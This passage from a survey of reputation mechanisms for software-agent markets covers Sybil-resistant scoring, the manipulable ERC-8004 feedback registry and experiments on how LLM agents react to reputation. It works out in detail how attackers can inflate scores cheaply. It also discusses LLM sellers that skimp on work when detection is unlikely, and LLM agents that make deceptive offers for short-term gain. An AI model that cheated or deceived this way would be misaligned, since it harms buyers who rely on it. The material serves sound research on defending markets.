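MeritRank can compute scores from random walks that start at a trusted point and move from rater to rated agent. An agent's score reflects how often the walks reach it. At every step, a walk ends with probability α. With α = 0.4, a walk that has reached the attacker continues for 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 more steps on average, so it can visit at most 1.5 false identities on average, however many the attacker creates. At α = 0.1 the figure would be 9. Ending walks early also reduces the credit that honest sellers far from the starting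 point receive, because only about a fifth of walks survive three steps at α = 0.4.

A second adjustment lowers an agent's score if walks reach it only through one other agent, as they would reach false identities hiding behind their owner. Nasrulin and colleagues multiply such scores by 1 − β. An honest seller with a single customer gets the same deduction. An attacker could probably avoid the deduction by having two of its identities serve some honest customers and both recommend its other identities.

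Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on 153 weeks of posts, likes and votes by 2,057 users of the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation whose members run a digital currency. The simulated attacker was one of the ten most reputable members and attacked every week after the twentieth. Both adjustments limited the attacker's gain, and random-walk scores resisted the attack better than maximum-flow scores. The second adjustment distorted honest members' scores less relative to the protection it gave. They also write that setting β to 0 eliminates the gain, but in their formula β = 0 means no deduction, so they presumably meant 1.

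Their third adjustment, which gives less weight to old ratings, made the attack more profitable because the attacker could add new identities every week, and their fresh ratings counted for more than the older ratings of honest members. This conflicts with the advice to forget old ratings in the beta model, where forgetting helps a buyer notice that a seller has changed. A designer can help buyers notice such changes and still limit the attack by forgetting old reports about a seller's work while continuing to count how long a rater has been an established member.

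### Bounding the damage without deterring the attack

The methods described so far limit scores, while *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) bounds what honest users lose. Christiano compares the honest users' total gain with what they would have earned if they had known one another from the start and dealt only among themselves, and shows how to keep the difference small whatever the dishonest users do and however many there are.

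A central planner decides how likely each pair of users is to interact, starting with every pair always interacting. After each deal the users report their payoffs, and a learning algorithm adjusts the probabilities, separating some pairs and reuniting others. If one side gains more than the other, payments between them even out the gains. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so two groups with opposite tastes can both benefit.

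If users average *k* interactions each, every dishonest user causes the honest ones a total loss on the order of ρ × *k*^(2/3), where ρ is the most a user can gain or lose in one deal. In the example market, where ρ is 10, the loss over 1,000 deals is on the order of 10 × 100 = 1,000, whereas a cheat that nobody avoided could cause a loss of 10,000. Christiano also proved that no method can reduce the loss below the order of ρ × √*k*, because honest users must make some bad deals before they can tell who is dishonest.

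The limit applies to each identity, so it gives little protection if identities are free. An attacker could create 1,000 identities, skimp once with each and cause the full loss of 10,000. Christiano assumes that identities are verifiable and says the bounds are "not tight enough to discourage such an attack". He suggests that a new user deposit at least ρ before each deal with an established user. In the example market this is 10 for each open order, the same deposit that stops an owner from accepting a thousand prepaid orders under a new name.

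| Method | Limit on the attacker | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | Order of √*n* log *n* false identities per attack edge | Few friendships with honest people |
| SybilLimit | Order of log *n* false identities per attack edge | Few friendships with honest people |
| MeritRank, α = 0.4 | False identities visited 1.5 times per walk that reaches the attacker | A trusted starting point |
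| Christiano's scheme | Loss per identity that grows more slowly than the number of deals | Verifiable identities and a central planner |

Christiano's scheme is the furthest from practical use. It handles deals one at a time and needs heavy central computation. It can only accept or reject a proposed partner, not pick the best of several hundred. He estimated that with plausible numbers, each user might need tens of thousands of deals before the guarantee became useful. An honest user could also gain by slightly understating its payoffs.

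### A test on payments between agents

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the flow idea to real payments by software agents. It uses records from x402, a protocol in which a web server answers a request with a price and the buyer's program resends the request with a signed payment. The payments are public because they settle on blockchains. The data cover 66 million payments over the 157 days up to 26 August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. All four researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollar used to settle most of these payments and so has a commercial interest in the protocol's success.

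Anduin scores services from payments instead of ratings. A buyer is linked to the providers it has already paid, which Ramji and colleagues call known providers. Other buyers that have paid the same providers are its co-users, and the services they pay for are the candidates. A candidate's score is the amount of money that can flow from the buyer through a known provider and a co-user to the candidate.

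A false co-user has to pay one of the buyer's known providers to get into this network, and the attacker loses that money because it doesn't control the provider. Payments from false buyers to the attacker's own service cost only the transaction fee, since the rest returns to the attacker. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker that spends *m* at the known providers cannot raise its service's score above *m*, however many identities it uses.

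Plain maximum flow ranked candidates poorly because all flow has to pass through the buyer's own few payments. Many candidates therefore reach the same ceiling, and 78% of buyers saw ties. The researchers then tried two looser versions. Suppose a buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a candidate, and another has paid $1 to each. The maximum flow to the candidate is 4. The summed version lets each co-user draw on the buyer's $4 separately, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The amplified version multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid the candidate and lets them share the result, which gives 8. The attacker's limit of *m* still holds in both versions, because the money that false co-users have spent at the known provider restricts the flow.

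To test accuracy, Ramji and colleagues used payments from the 90 days before 21 June to check whether each method gave first place to the next new provider a buyer paid. They then calculated the smallest sum that would put an attacker's service first, or in the top ten, for all 813 buyers in the test, who had spent $41,331 in total.

| Ranking method | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top ten |
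|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Spending by co-users | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The amplified version reached 23.6% when it used the logarithm of the amounts paid, but the attack cost of $8,259, or 20% of the buyers' spending, is for the version that scored 22.8%. This is much more accurate than using the number of buyers. Counting co-users is just as accurate, though, so Anduin's advantage over it is that an attacker has to spend 23 times as much.

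That cost protects some buyers much better than others. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291. The attacker would recover this if the buyer moved about two days of its spending to the false service. Taking first place for the 79 largest buyers, who accounted for 91% of the spending, would cost $5,490.

The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the buyer's known providers. An attacker that runs one honest, useful service at a cent per call could become a known provider for many buyers. Its false co-users could then pay that service and lose only the fees, so the limit would no longer hold. Anduin can also count the same payment toward several services, so the same false co-users could support ten of the attacker's services for little more than the price of one. Deducting the flow, as in the maximum-flow example, would prevent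 this.

The accuracy figures are based on which provider buyers chose next, not on whether the service was good. Just over half of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, which does not show whether the buyer was satisfied. Ramji and colleagues obtained their best accuracy, 25.5%, by counting the days on which a buyer had paid a provider. An attacker cannot accumulate days faster, but the researchers left this version out of the cost comparison because they could not assign a monetary cost to waiting.

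The test also covered only a small part of the market. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90 days, 3,656 paid anyone in the next 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new provider that at least two buyers had already paid. The results may not hold for the many buyers that appeared only once.

### Newcomers without links

All of these defences work by ignoring agents that have no links to the observer. An honest newcomer has no links either, so nothing in the network distinguishes it from a new false identity. Any rule that gave honest newcomers a positive score would therefore give new false identities the same score.

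In Anduin, a new service has no score until some co-user has paid for it. Even among services with at least two buyers, the provider that a buyer chose next was missing from the buyer's list of candidates 9% of the time with 90 days of records, and 30% with 15 days. A new buyer cannot rank any providers because it has no known providers to start from. Ramji and colleagues suggest that it could start from a curated list, which brings back a small central authority much like EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

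EigenTrust lets peers choose a source with a score of zero about one time in ten, so that newcomers can earn their first ratings. This works only while false identities are scarce. If ten honest newcomers are among 1,000 peers with a score of zero and the rest are false identities, only one in a hundred of these choices, on average, reaches an honest newcomer. Seuken and Parkes assume a tiny cost for each new identity for a similar reason. If identities were free, an attacker could live on the small amounts of work that agents do for strangers.

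In the example market, the entry fee of 11.1 that deters whitewashing would make those 990 identities cost nearly 11,000. Buyers could then reserve a few orders for unlinked sellers and pay for them on delivery. A satisfied buyer would give an honest newcomer its first link.

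## Testing a mechanism and auditing it in use

The suspensions, entry fees and flow limits for the example market depend on estimates, such as the share of skimped jobs that are detected. A designer has to test them before launch, usually in simulation, and check them again once real agents are trading. The designer needs to measure how well the scores predict conduct, how much the mechanism adds to what buyers and sellers earn, and what an attack costs compared with what it brings in.

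### What to measure

Scores predict well if, for example, sellers rated 0.8 do good work about 80% of the time. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with a good job counted as 1 and a bad one as 0. The system with the smaller error can still be worse for a buyer. Suppose half the sellers do good work 90% of the time and the rest 40% of the time. System X rates the two groups 0.7 and 0.6, while system Y rates them 0.9 and 0.68. Y has the slightly smaller error, 0.204 against 0.205. But suppose a buyer gains 5 from a good job and loses 10 from a bad one, and so hires any seller rated above two thirds. With X it hires only the better group and gains 3.5 per job on average. With Y it hires from both groups and loses 0.25 per job. A test should therefore also count how often the scores lead to the wrong decision.

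Buyers learn how a seller behaves only by hiring it, so they never find out whether the sellers they turned away would have worked honestly. Placing a few orders at random with low-scoring sellers would show this.

To measure what the mechanism adds, a designer needs a baseline. If 100 buyers want a job done, 80 of them buy, and 72 get honest work, then 8 are cheated. Each honest job produces a joint gain of 9 for buyer and seller, and each cheated one a joint loss of 1, so the total gain is 72 × 9 − 8 × 1 = 640, of a possible 900. Buyers get 280 of this and sellers 360, including 72 for the cheats. If nobody would have traded without the scores, the mechanism added 640. If 50 of the buyers already had a seller they trusted, those deals would have produced 450 anyway, and the mechanism added only 190.

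The third measurement compares the attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to move a score or rank to a chosen level, with the attacker's earnings. If an attack costs 20 and the attacker gains 9 by skimping on each prepaid order the higher score wins, the attack is profitable only if the score wins at least three orders. Ramji and colleagues estimated the attack cost for Anduin, but the earnings also depend on how many buyers rely on the score.

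### The ART competitions and the choice of opponents

Researchers tried to compare trust models on common ground with the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed, which Karen Fullam and colleagues specified in 2005. Teams entered programs in international competitions from 2006 to 2008. Each program ran an art appraiser whose clients paid a fixed fee to have paintings valued. An appraiser knew some eras of art well and others badly, so in each round it could:

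1. buy opinions on a painting from rival appraisers, who might sell careless or false ones;
2. buy a rival's assessment of how far to trust a third appraiser;
3. decide how much weight to give each opinion, after which the simulator combined them into a valuation;
4. learn the painting's true value and see which rivals had been accurate.

Accurate appraisers attracted more clients, and the program with the most money at the end won. A team from Southampton that included Teacy, Huynh and Jennings, who had worked on TRAVOS and FIRE, won in 2006.

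The prize went to a whole strategy, including how much to spend on opinions and whether to sell honest ones, so a program could do well with a mediocre trust model. Unlike most markets, the simulator also revealed the true value of every painting, which made it easy to test a rival directly and reduced the need for witnesses. A ranking held only for the programs that entered, because trusting everybody is cheap and successful among honest appraisers but disastrous among liars.

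Simulations that researchers run on their own models have the same weakness, because the researcher chooses the cheats. A test against Jøsang and Ismail's seller, which turns bad after 25 good jobs, favours a beta estimate that gives old reports less weight, while a test against a seller that does good work 60% of the time, at random, favours equal weights. If reports are accurate, the random seller scores above the hiring threshold 9% of the time after 100 equally weighted reports, but about 19% of the time with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen pointed out in 2009 that researchers often tested trust systems only against agents that cheated at random. They wrote attackers that used only well-timed sequences of honest and dishonest sales, and these cheated profitably under several established systems. A simulation should therefore include an attacker that knows the scoring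 rule and searches for the most profitable response to it.

A 2009 survey by Kevin Hoffman, David Zage and Cristina Nita-Rotaru sorts attacks on reputation systems into five classes, which can serve as a checklist.

| Attack | What the attacker does | A test in the example market |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Raises its own score with false praise | Give one seller 100 identities and see whether any passes two thirds |
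| Whitewashing | Escapes a bad record by starting again | Compare a seller that skimps and re-enters each time with an honest one |
| Slander | Files false complaints about others | Find the cheapest way to push an honest seller below two thirds |
| Orchestrated attack | Combines several methods, with accomplices in different roles | Let some accomplices earn credibility as witnesses while others cheat, then swap them |
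| Denial of service | Stops scores from being computed or delivered | Switch the scoring service off and see whether buyers stop trading or hire blindly |

### A public registry to audit

Simulation can't show which attacks people will attempt. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that represents each agent as a token, offers a rare chance to observe them because its records are public. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and feedback record on all three networks up to 13 May 2026.

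The standard has three registries. The identity registry issues the tokens, each of which can link to a file describing the agent. The reputation registry stores feedback. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the three networks.

They counted 173,473 registered agents, few of which seem to be active. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service. These percentages rely on what the files declare, so fewer agents may actually respond to orders, although the paper's abstract calls the service endpoints live. More than half of the Ethereum registrations had no file at all. The same stock description of a trading agent is used for 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust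 Network?*, a study posted on a research forum, OB-David found no recorded client for about 95% of the agents on Ethereum by 9 June. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how much a registry is used.

Anyone may leave feedback on an agent except its owner and the operators the owner has authorised. A record contains a number, up to two free-form tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with details. The three networks held 155,300 such records, 122,798 of them on Base.

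The registry stores no overall score. A buyer calls a function with a list of reviewers and, if it wants, a tag. The function returns a plain average:

score = sum of the selected values ÷ number of selected records.

The average leaves out records that their reviewers have revoked. A buyer must name at least one reviewer to include, but the registry supplies the addresses of everyone who has rated the agent, so the buyer can list them all and exclude nobody. Xiong and colleagues used this unfiltered average as their baseline and asked whether it meets four conditions for a score that buyers can rely on while somebody is trying to manipulate it.

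### Four conditions for a usable score

An average is meaningful only if its numbers measure the same thing on the same scale. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of these were revenue figures, mostly in the hundreds or thousands. An agent with two ratings of 90 and a revenue entry of 1,600 would average 593. Another 2,946 records tagged "trade" all had the value 0, which probably stands for "false" but lowers an average as much as the worst possible rating would. Averaging only records with the same tag does not solve this. Among the 19 Ethereum records tagged "review", the median was 4 and the upper quartile 86, evidently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

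**Robustness.** No small group should be able to move the score as far as it likes. The contract accepts any value up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so one record is enough. To move an agent with *n* ratings from an average of *m* to a target τ, an attacker submits

(*n* + 1) × τ − *n* × *m*.

If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 80, a single rating of 290 raises the average to 90, since 21 × 90 − 20 × 80 = 290. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would lower that average to 0.

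If the contract rejected values above 100, the attacker would need several ratings of 100, namely

*n* × (τ − *m*) ÷ (100 − τ),

rounded up. Lifting the same agent from 80 to 90 then takes 20 × 10 ÷ 10 = 20 ratings. Most agents have far fewer than 20 to outweigh. Among ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needs one more rating of 100 to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the network, need five or fewer.

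The registry does not require a reviewer to have dealt with the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of the records on each network contained neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have bought something without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of them may never have paid the agent they reviewed, because the test counts a payment to any recipient. The test also misses reviewers who used a free service or paid in another way, so the remaining 93.8% did not necessarily invent their experience.

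**Cost of manipulation.** Moving a score should cost more than the attacker can gain from it. The only charge for a record is gas, the network's fee for processing a transaction. The median fee per record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Since the median agent needs one extra rating to reach 90, these are also the median costs of the manipulation. The 20 ratings in the example cost about $0.05 on Base and $1.10 on Ethereum.

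Xiong and colleagues compared the cost on Base with the payments that agents there had received. The median was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one record. The comparison is loose because past payments don't measure what an attacker would earn, and the median covers only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them. The study also did not examine whether any buyer acted on the scores. Still, the gap is so wide that better data would be unlikely to close it. In the example market, skimping on a single prepaid order yields 9, or 180 times the 5 cents.

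None of the four conditions tests whether scores predict conduct, but one comparison comes close. Some agents have registered on more than one network and collected feedback on each. If the scores reflected how an agent behaves, its scores on different networks should tend to agree. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation was 0.05, and among 28 on both Ethereum and Base it was 0.14. Neither differs significantly from zero. (The agents declare these links themselves, so a few may be false.)

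*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on the same forum as OB-David's study, would merge an agent's scores from all networks into one. With scores like these, the merged score would be an average of unrelated numbers, and an attacker could manipulate it on whichever network charged the lowest fees. Xiong and colleagues recommend making the scores on each network reliable first.

### Who wrote the ratings

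The rule against rating one's own agent checks only the address, so an owner can evade it with a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for such wallets by tracing their funding, since a new address must receive some of the network's currency before it can pay a fee. They identified each reviewer's first funder, traced the funders back to their sources, and flagged reviewers with a common source, including reviewers on different networks. They excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) because these often serve many unrelated users.

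| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for the last row, but under either set, most rated agents on two of the three networks would have no reputation without the flagged reviewers.

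It is less certain that those reviewers are frauds. A company that brings newcomers to a network may pay each customer's first fee, so all its customers would share a funder. An exchange that pays withdrawals from an ordinary account would also link thousands of strangers. The study's data include companies that bring in newcomers, but show them handing out tokens, not money. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed 6,909 of the tokens to separate addresses. Xiong and colleagues report no false-positive rate.

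The payment records also leave it unclear whether the flagged reviewers are genuine. On Base, 770 feedback records declare a payment, and 713 of them come from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that declared payments can't show whether feedback is genuine, because the registry never checks them. But they also matched 669 of the records to settled payments, nearly all through one escrow service, so at least 612 flagged records refer to real payments. The flagged reviewers could be a platform's customers, or one owner paying itself through several wallets, and the shared funder fits either explanation.

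The method can also miss fraud. Its main test excludes wallets funded through smart contracts, so it did not catch one operator on Base who funded 80 wallets this way. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never did anything again. The researchers found this group through a separate search that traced contract funding back to the person behind it. An attacker who funded each wallet by withdrawing from a large exchange would be harder to find, because the wallets would be mixed with those of ordinary customers.

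Behaviour gives stronger evidence than funding, and it differs by network. On Ethereum, among affected agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median agent's score by 11 points. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid file and a service, but only 9% of those with no file. Someone trying to win orders would also concentrate on agents with a valid file and a service.

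On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of the network's total. Of those records, 73% gave a score of 70. The reviewers were surely coordinated, but 70 is an odd score for bought praise, and removing flagged feedback on that network raised the median affected score by 9 points. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that had no file. A buyer could hardly find out what such an agent does, let alone hire it, so whoever wrote the ratings probably had some purpose other than winning orders.

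The percentages in the table therefore measure coordination, and fraud is only one of its causes. An auditor could estimate the error rate by running the method on wallets known to belong to different people, such as the customers of one exchange, and by checking a random sample of flagged reviewers by hand. The 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain is only 45 addresses, so an auditor could check them all. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, was more cautious about the first 10,000 agents. One address had written 645 of their 980 feedback records, and Liu marked it as a concentration that users of the data should investigate, without calling it malicious.

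### The standard's own warnings

Under the standard, buyers were meant to choose reviewers they trust, filter by tag, and leave harder calculations to outside services. The standard never offered the unfiltered average as a measure of trust. The deployed version warns that this average is open to Sybil attacks, and Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.4*, the documentation of a software library for the standard, repeats that the list of reviewers must not be empty.

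Xiong and colleagues answer that these defences do not yet work because no established service rates the reviewers, the same tag can mean different things, and outside services have to start from the same feedback. This objection is sound for a buyer new to the market. A buyer that already knows some reviewers could apply the flow methods and would lose little if the other 150,000 records were worthless. But it will seldom find a reviewer it knows, and accepting only records with a payment reference or a task link would leave it about 800 on Base.

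The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) allowed a client to give feedback only if the agent had authorised it when accepting the task. A later draft on Ethereum's site kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that false identities could still inflate an agent's reputation. The deployed contract dropped both rules.

Dropping the authorisation made some sense, because an agent that decides who may review it can exclude clients it expects to complain. It also made slander possible, since a stranger can now rate any agent. Dropping the limit lets the registry hold response times and revenues as well as ratings, but it also allows a single rating of 290.

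### What the proposed repairs would cost an attacker

Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that discovery tools can hide inactive ones, and a register that fixes the unit and range of each tag. Their other proposals are meant to counter manipulation. The table shows how these would affect the earlier attack, assuming that all 20 honest ratings are 80 and the attacker wants a score of 90. Each row adds a rule to the ones above it.

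| Rule added | What the attacker needs | Cost on Base |
|---|---|---|
| None, as deployed | One rating of 290 | $0.003 |
| No rating above 100 | 20 ratings of 100 | $0.05 |
| Median in place of the average | 20 ratings of 100 | $0.05 |
| One rating per reviewer | 20 wallets | $0.05, plus transfers to fund them |
| Proof of payment with each rating | 20 payments to its own agent | The same, plus payment fees |
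| Each funding group counts as one reviewer | 20 wallets with unrelated funders | Unknown, but higher |

The median limits the effect of one extreme rating, but it doesn't stop someone from shifting the score by rating from many wallets. With 20 ratings of 80 and 20 of 100, the median is 90. The limit of one rating per reviewer does address repeated ratings, such as those from one reviewer on Base who had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

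Grouping reviewers by funder is the first rule in the table that makes the attack much harder. If all 20 false ratings came from one group and counted as one, even a plain average would rise only from 80 to 81. But the rule would also count a platform's thousand real customers as one reviewer, so the funding method's error rate matters. Xiong and colleagues suggest an attested identity as another way to group reviewers, which would avoid this problem for anyone willing to obtain one.

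The last proposal is to make influence expensive, either by weighting each rating by the money paid or by requiring a stake that the reviewer forfeits after a successful dispute. In the example market, with prices in dollars, 20 ratings would have to cost more than $9, or $0.45 each, to make one skimmed order unprofitable. That is about 170 times the current fee on Base. If the higher score brought in ten orders, each rating would have to cost more than $4.50. A stake, like a seller's deposit, requires someone to judge disputes, and the registry has no judge.

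Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper after receiving its comments. Some developers had already built parts of the remedy for their own users. One variant of the contract restricts ratings to between 0 and 100, and one service ignores the registry's average and computes its own score. *AgentValve* (2026), an October proposal for authorising payments in open agent markets, cites the study as a reason not to rely directly on the registry's feedback, and instead caps the credit that honest agents extend to any part of a trust network, much as in the maximum-flow example.

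## Checking how language-model agents respond to reputation

The penalties for the example market depend on sellers valuing future trade and buyers acting on scores. An LLM agent decides by generating text in response to a prompt and is not guaranteed to weigh the 5 gained by skimping today against the 4 lost on each later job, so designers have to test its behavior by experiment.

### Societies with and without records

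Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early test in 2024 with a donor game, a standard setting for studying indirect reciprocity. In each round, one agent could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. Donors could see how their partner had recently treated others. The agents that earned the most survived into the next generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Societies built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous than those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those built on GPT-4o.

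Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested the effect of reputation records by removing them. Their system, RepuNet, uses prompts instead of a scoring formula. After each encounter, it prompts the agent to describe its partner in words and rate it from −1 to 1, and separately to assess its own standing. The agent then decides whether to keep the partner for future dealings and whether to gossip. A listener rates the gossip's credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much of the earlier gossip seemed unreliable.

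Ren and colleagues put 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini into three situations. In the first, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. In the second, agents choose whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving scheme. In the third, an investor hands money to a trustee, the money doubles, and the trustee can break its promise about how to share it. The table gives the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, across five runs.

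| What agents had | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Records only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. If all the agents played equally often, the self-interested ones must have cooperated at least 86% of the time to bring the average to 93%. Without records or gossip, even the altruistic ones could have cooperated at most 18% of the time. The self-interested agents therefore cooperated despite their prompts, while altruistic prompts alone were not enough to sustain cooperation.

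Gossip added only two to four percentage points, probably because 20 agents that keep meeting soon know one another. In a large market where most pairs are strangers, reports from others should matter more. Ren and colleagues also found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy scheme was positive, and concluded that LLM agents, unlike people, prefer to share good news. But about 85% of these agents were joining the scheme by the end, so the gossip may have been accurate. To show a bias, Ren and colleagues would have to compare how often agents gossip after good and bad encounters.

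Agents also need to identify bad partners before they can avoid them. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) places a covert adversary in repeated negotiations among several agents. After each game, the agents assess one another by reporting feedback to the beta formula, scoring five fixed aspects of behaviour, or applying criteria of their own. Agents that tracked trust identified the adversary within a few games. The paper treats reaching a good agreement as a separate problem from knowing whom to trust.

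### Why an agent behaves well

An LLM seller may work honestly because it considers how its conduct will affect its future trade, because it imitates the many texts in its training data in which people cooperate, or because its training rewarded honesty. A reputation penalty influences only a seller that takes it into account. A seller that imitates cooperative text may behave differently when its owner rewrites the prompt, and one trained to be honest needs no penalty until its owner replaces the model.

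RepuNet's results have more than one possible explanation. The agents with records also received prompts about their own standing, which the agents without records never saw. Ren and colleagues included these prompts to help agents behave appropriately, so the prompts alone may have encouraged cooperation. A better control would keep every prompt and replace the ratings with random ones. If agents still cooperated, the wording would be a more likely cause than the records. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison with their neutral note.

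*Theory Grounded LLM Societies Coordination*, by de Curto and de Zarza, gives reasons to take imitation seriously. It cites findings that language models are biased towards cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and that they tend to cooperate more than people do. LLM agents may also change strategy for reasons they generate themselves, such as that a neighbour seems trustworthy, and these reasons need not reflect the payoffs.

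Even detailed behaviour over several rounds can leave the explanation open. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had two agents repeatedly choose quantities in a Cournot game, in which two sellers supply the same market and each one's output lowers the price for both. Both started at 5 units, the quantity that a purely self-interested seller would choose in a single round. One agent then cut its output to 4, the other followed a round later, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. The paper describes this as a gradual growth of trust and measures it by

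θ = (15 − 2 × own quantity − other's quantity) ÷ other's quantity.

θ is the weight an agent appears to give the other's profit. It was 0 at the start and 1 at the end.

In the usual form of the game, where the price is 15 minus the total quantity, the cuts raised each seller's profit from 25 to about 28. A seller that secretly returned to a higher output could earn nearly 32 for one round. A selfish seller would still keep its output low if it thought the game had a probability above 0.53 of continuing and that cheating would end the truce. The formula would then give it a θ of 1, although it did not care about the other's profit. The lower output is best only for the sellers, though the paper calls it the social optimum. Buyers would pay 7.50 per unit instead of 5, much like the buyers whose sellers agreed not to charge less than 10.

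An experimenter can use the example market to separate the explanations. If a seller has a 0.9 chance of getting another job, honesty pays only when buyers detect at least 14% of skimped jobs. The experimenter can therefore vary the chance of detection and, separately, reword the prompt without changing the payoffs.

| Change to the experiment | Seller that weighs the future | Seller that imitates cooperative text | Seller trained to be honest |
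|---|---|---|---|
| Detection falls from 50% to 5% | Starts skimping | Little change | No change |
| The prompt announces the last job | Starts skimping | Depends on the wording | No change |
| Plain labels replace words such as "trust" and "community" | No change | Cooperates less | No change |

The rows are less clear-cut in practice because a model has also read many stories about people who cheat when nobody is watching. An imitator might start skimping as soon as the prompt mentions a lower chance of detection. The test should therefore try many values for that chance and see where the seller switches. A seller that calculates will switch near 14%, or at about 42% if the chance of another job falls to 0.75, while an imitator has no reason to switch at either point.

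Buyers need the same kind of test. Ren and colleagues cite research by Elif Akata and others, who found that LLM agents in repeated games often defect permanently after one betrayal. If every buyer reacted this way to a bad report, the reported seller would be excluded permanently, whatever suspension the designer had chosen, and honest sellers would lose the benefit of the milder penalty.

### When owners copy whatever earns most

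Reputation can discourage cheating even if no agent considers the future consequences of its actions, provided that owners replace low-earning agents with copies of higher-earning ones. Evolutionary game theory studies this process. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when almost all agents use it, a small number using another strategy earn less and so do not spread.

In the example market, a seller that always works honestly earns 40 over its expected lifetime. Suppose buyers detect half of all skimped jobs and permanently refuse any seller they catch. A seller that always skimps then earns 9 for its first job and, after each job, has a 0.45 chance of getting another, so it earns 9 ÷ 0.55, or 16.4. Owners that copy the higher earner will choose honesty. If buyers detected only 5% of skimped jobs, a seller that always skimps would earn 62 and its strategy would spread. The two strategies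 earn the same when buyers detect 14% of skimped jobs, the same threshold as for a seller that calculates.

The process works only if owners wait long enough before comparing their agents' earnings. After one job, the cheat has earned 9 and the honest seller 4, and the honest seller's expected earnings do not overtake the cheat's until the fifth job. Owners who judged their agents by the first few sales would therefore copy cheats, even in a market whose penalties were large enough to make honesty more profitable over time.

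Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) build a trust mechanism on this theory in *Ev-Trust*. They argue that an LLM can easily produce deceptive offers, so self-interested agents have an incentive to deceive for short-term gain, and this behaviour can spread until trust collapses. According to the abstract of the first version, which Yang (2025) posted in December, the mechanism reduced malicious strategies and raised collective revenue. To judge stability, a designer would also need to know whether a small group of cheats could grow again after being suppressed.

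*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) shows how to test this. It measures the average payoff of each strategy against every other, then starts with equal numbers of three types and lets those that earn more than average grow, to see which types survive together. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) lets agents imitate one another's strategies under different forms of punishment, and finds that such societies can reproduce the growth of cooperation that mathematical models predict. Both methods copy strategies automatically, whereas real owners may keep a losing agent because switching is awkward or they never compare it with others.

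### Buyers that take the first acceptable offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which LLM agents act for both buyers and sellers. Each buyer agent received a request, such as particular dishes at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Because the market kept no records from one deal to the next, the study tested how buyers react to claims and offers, but not whether sellers care about their reputation.

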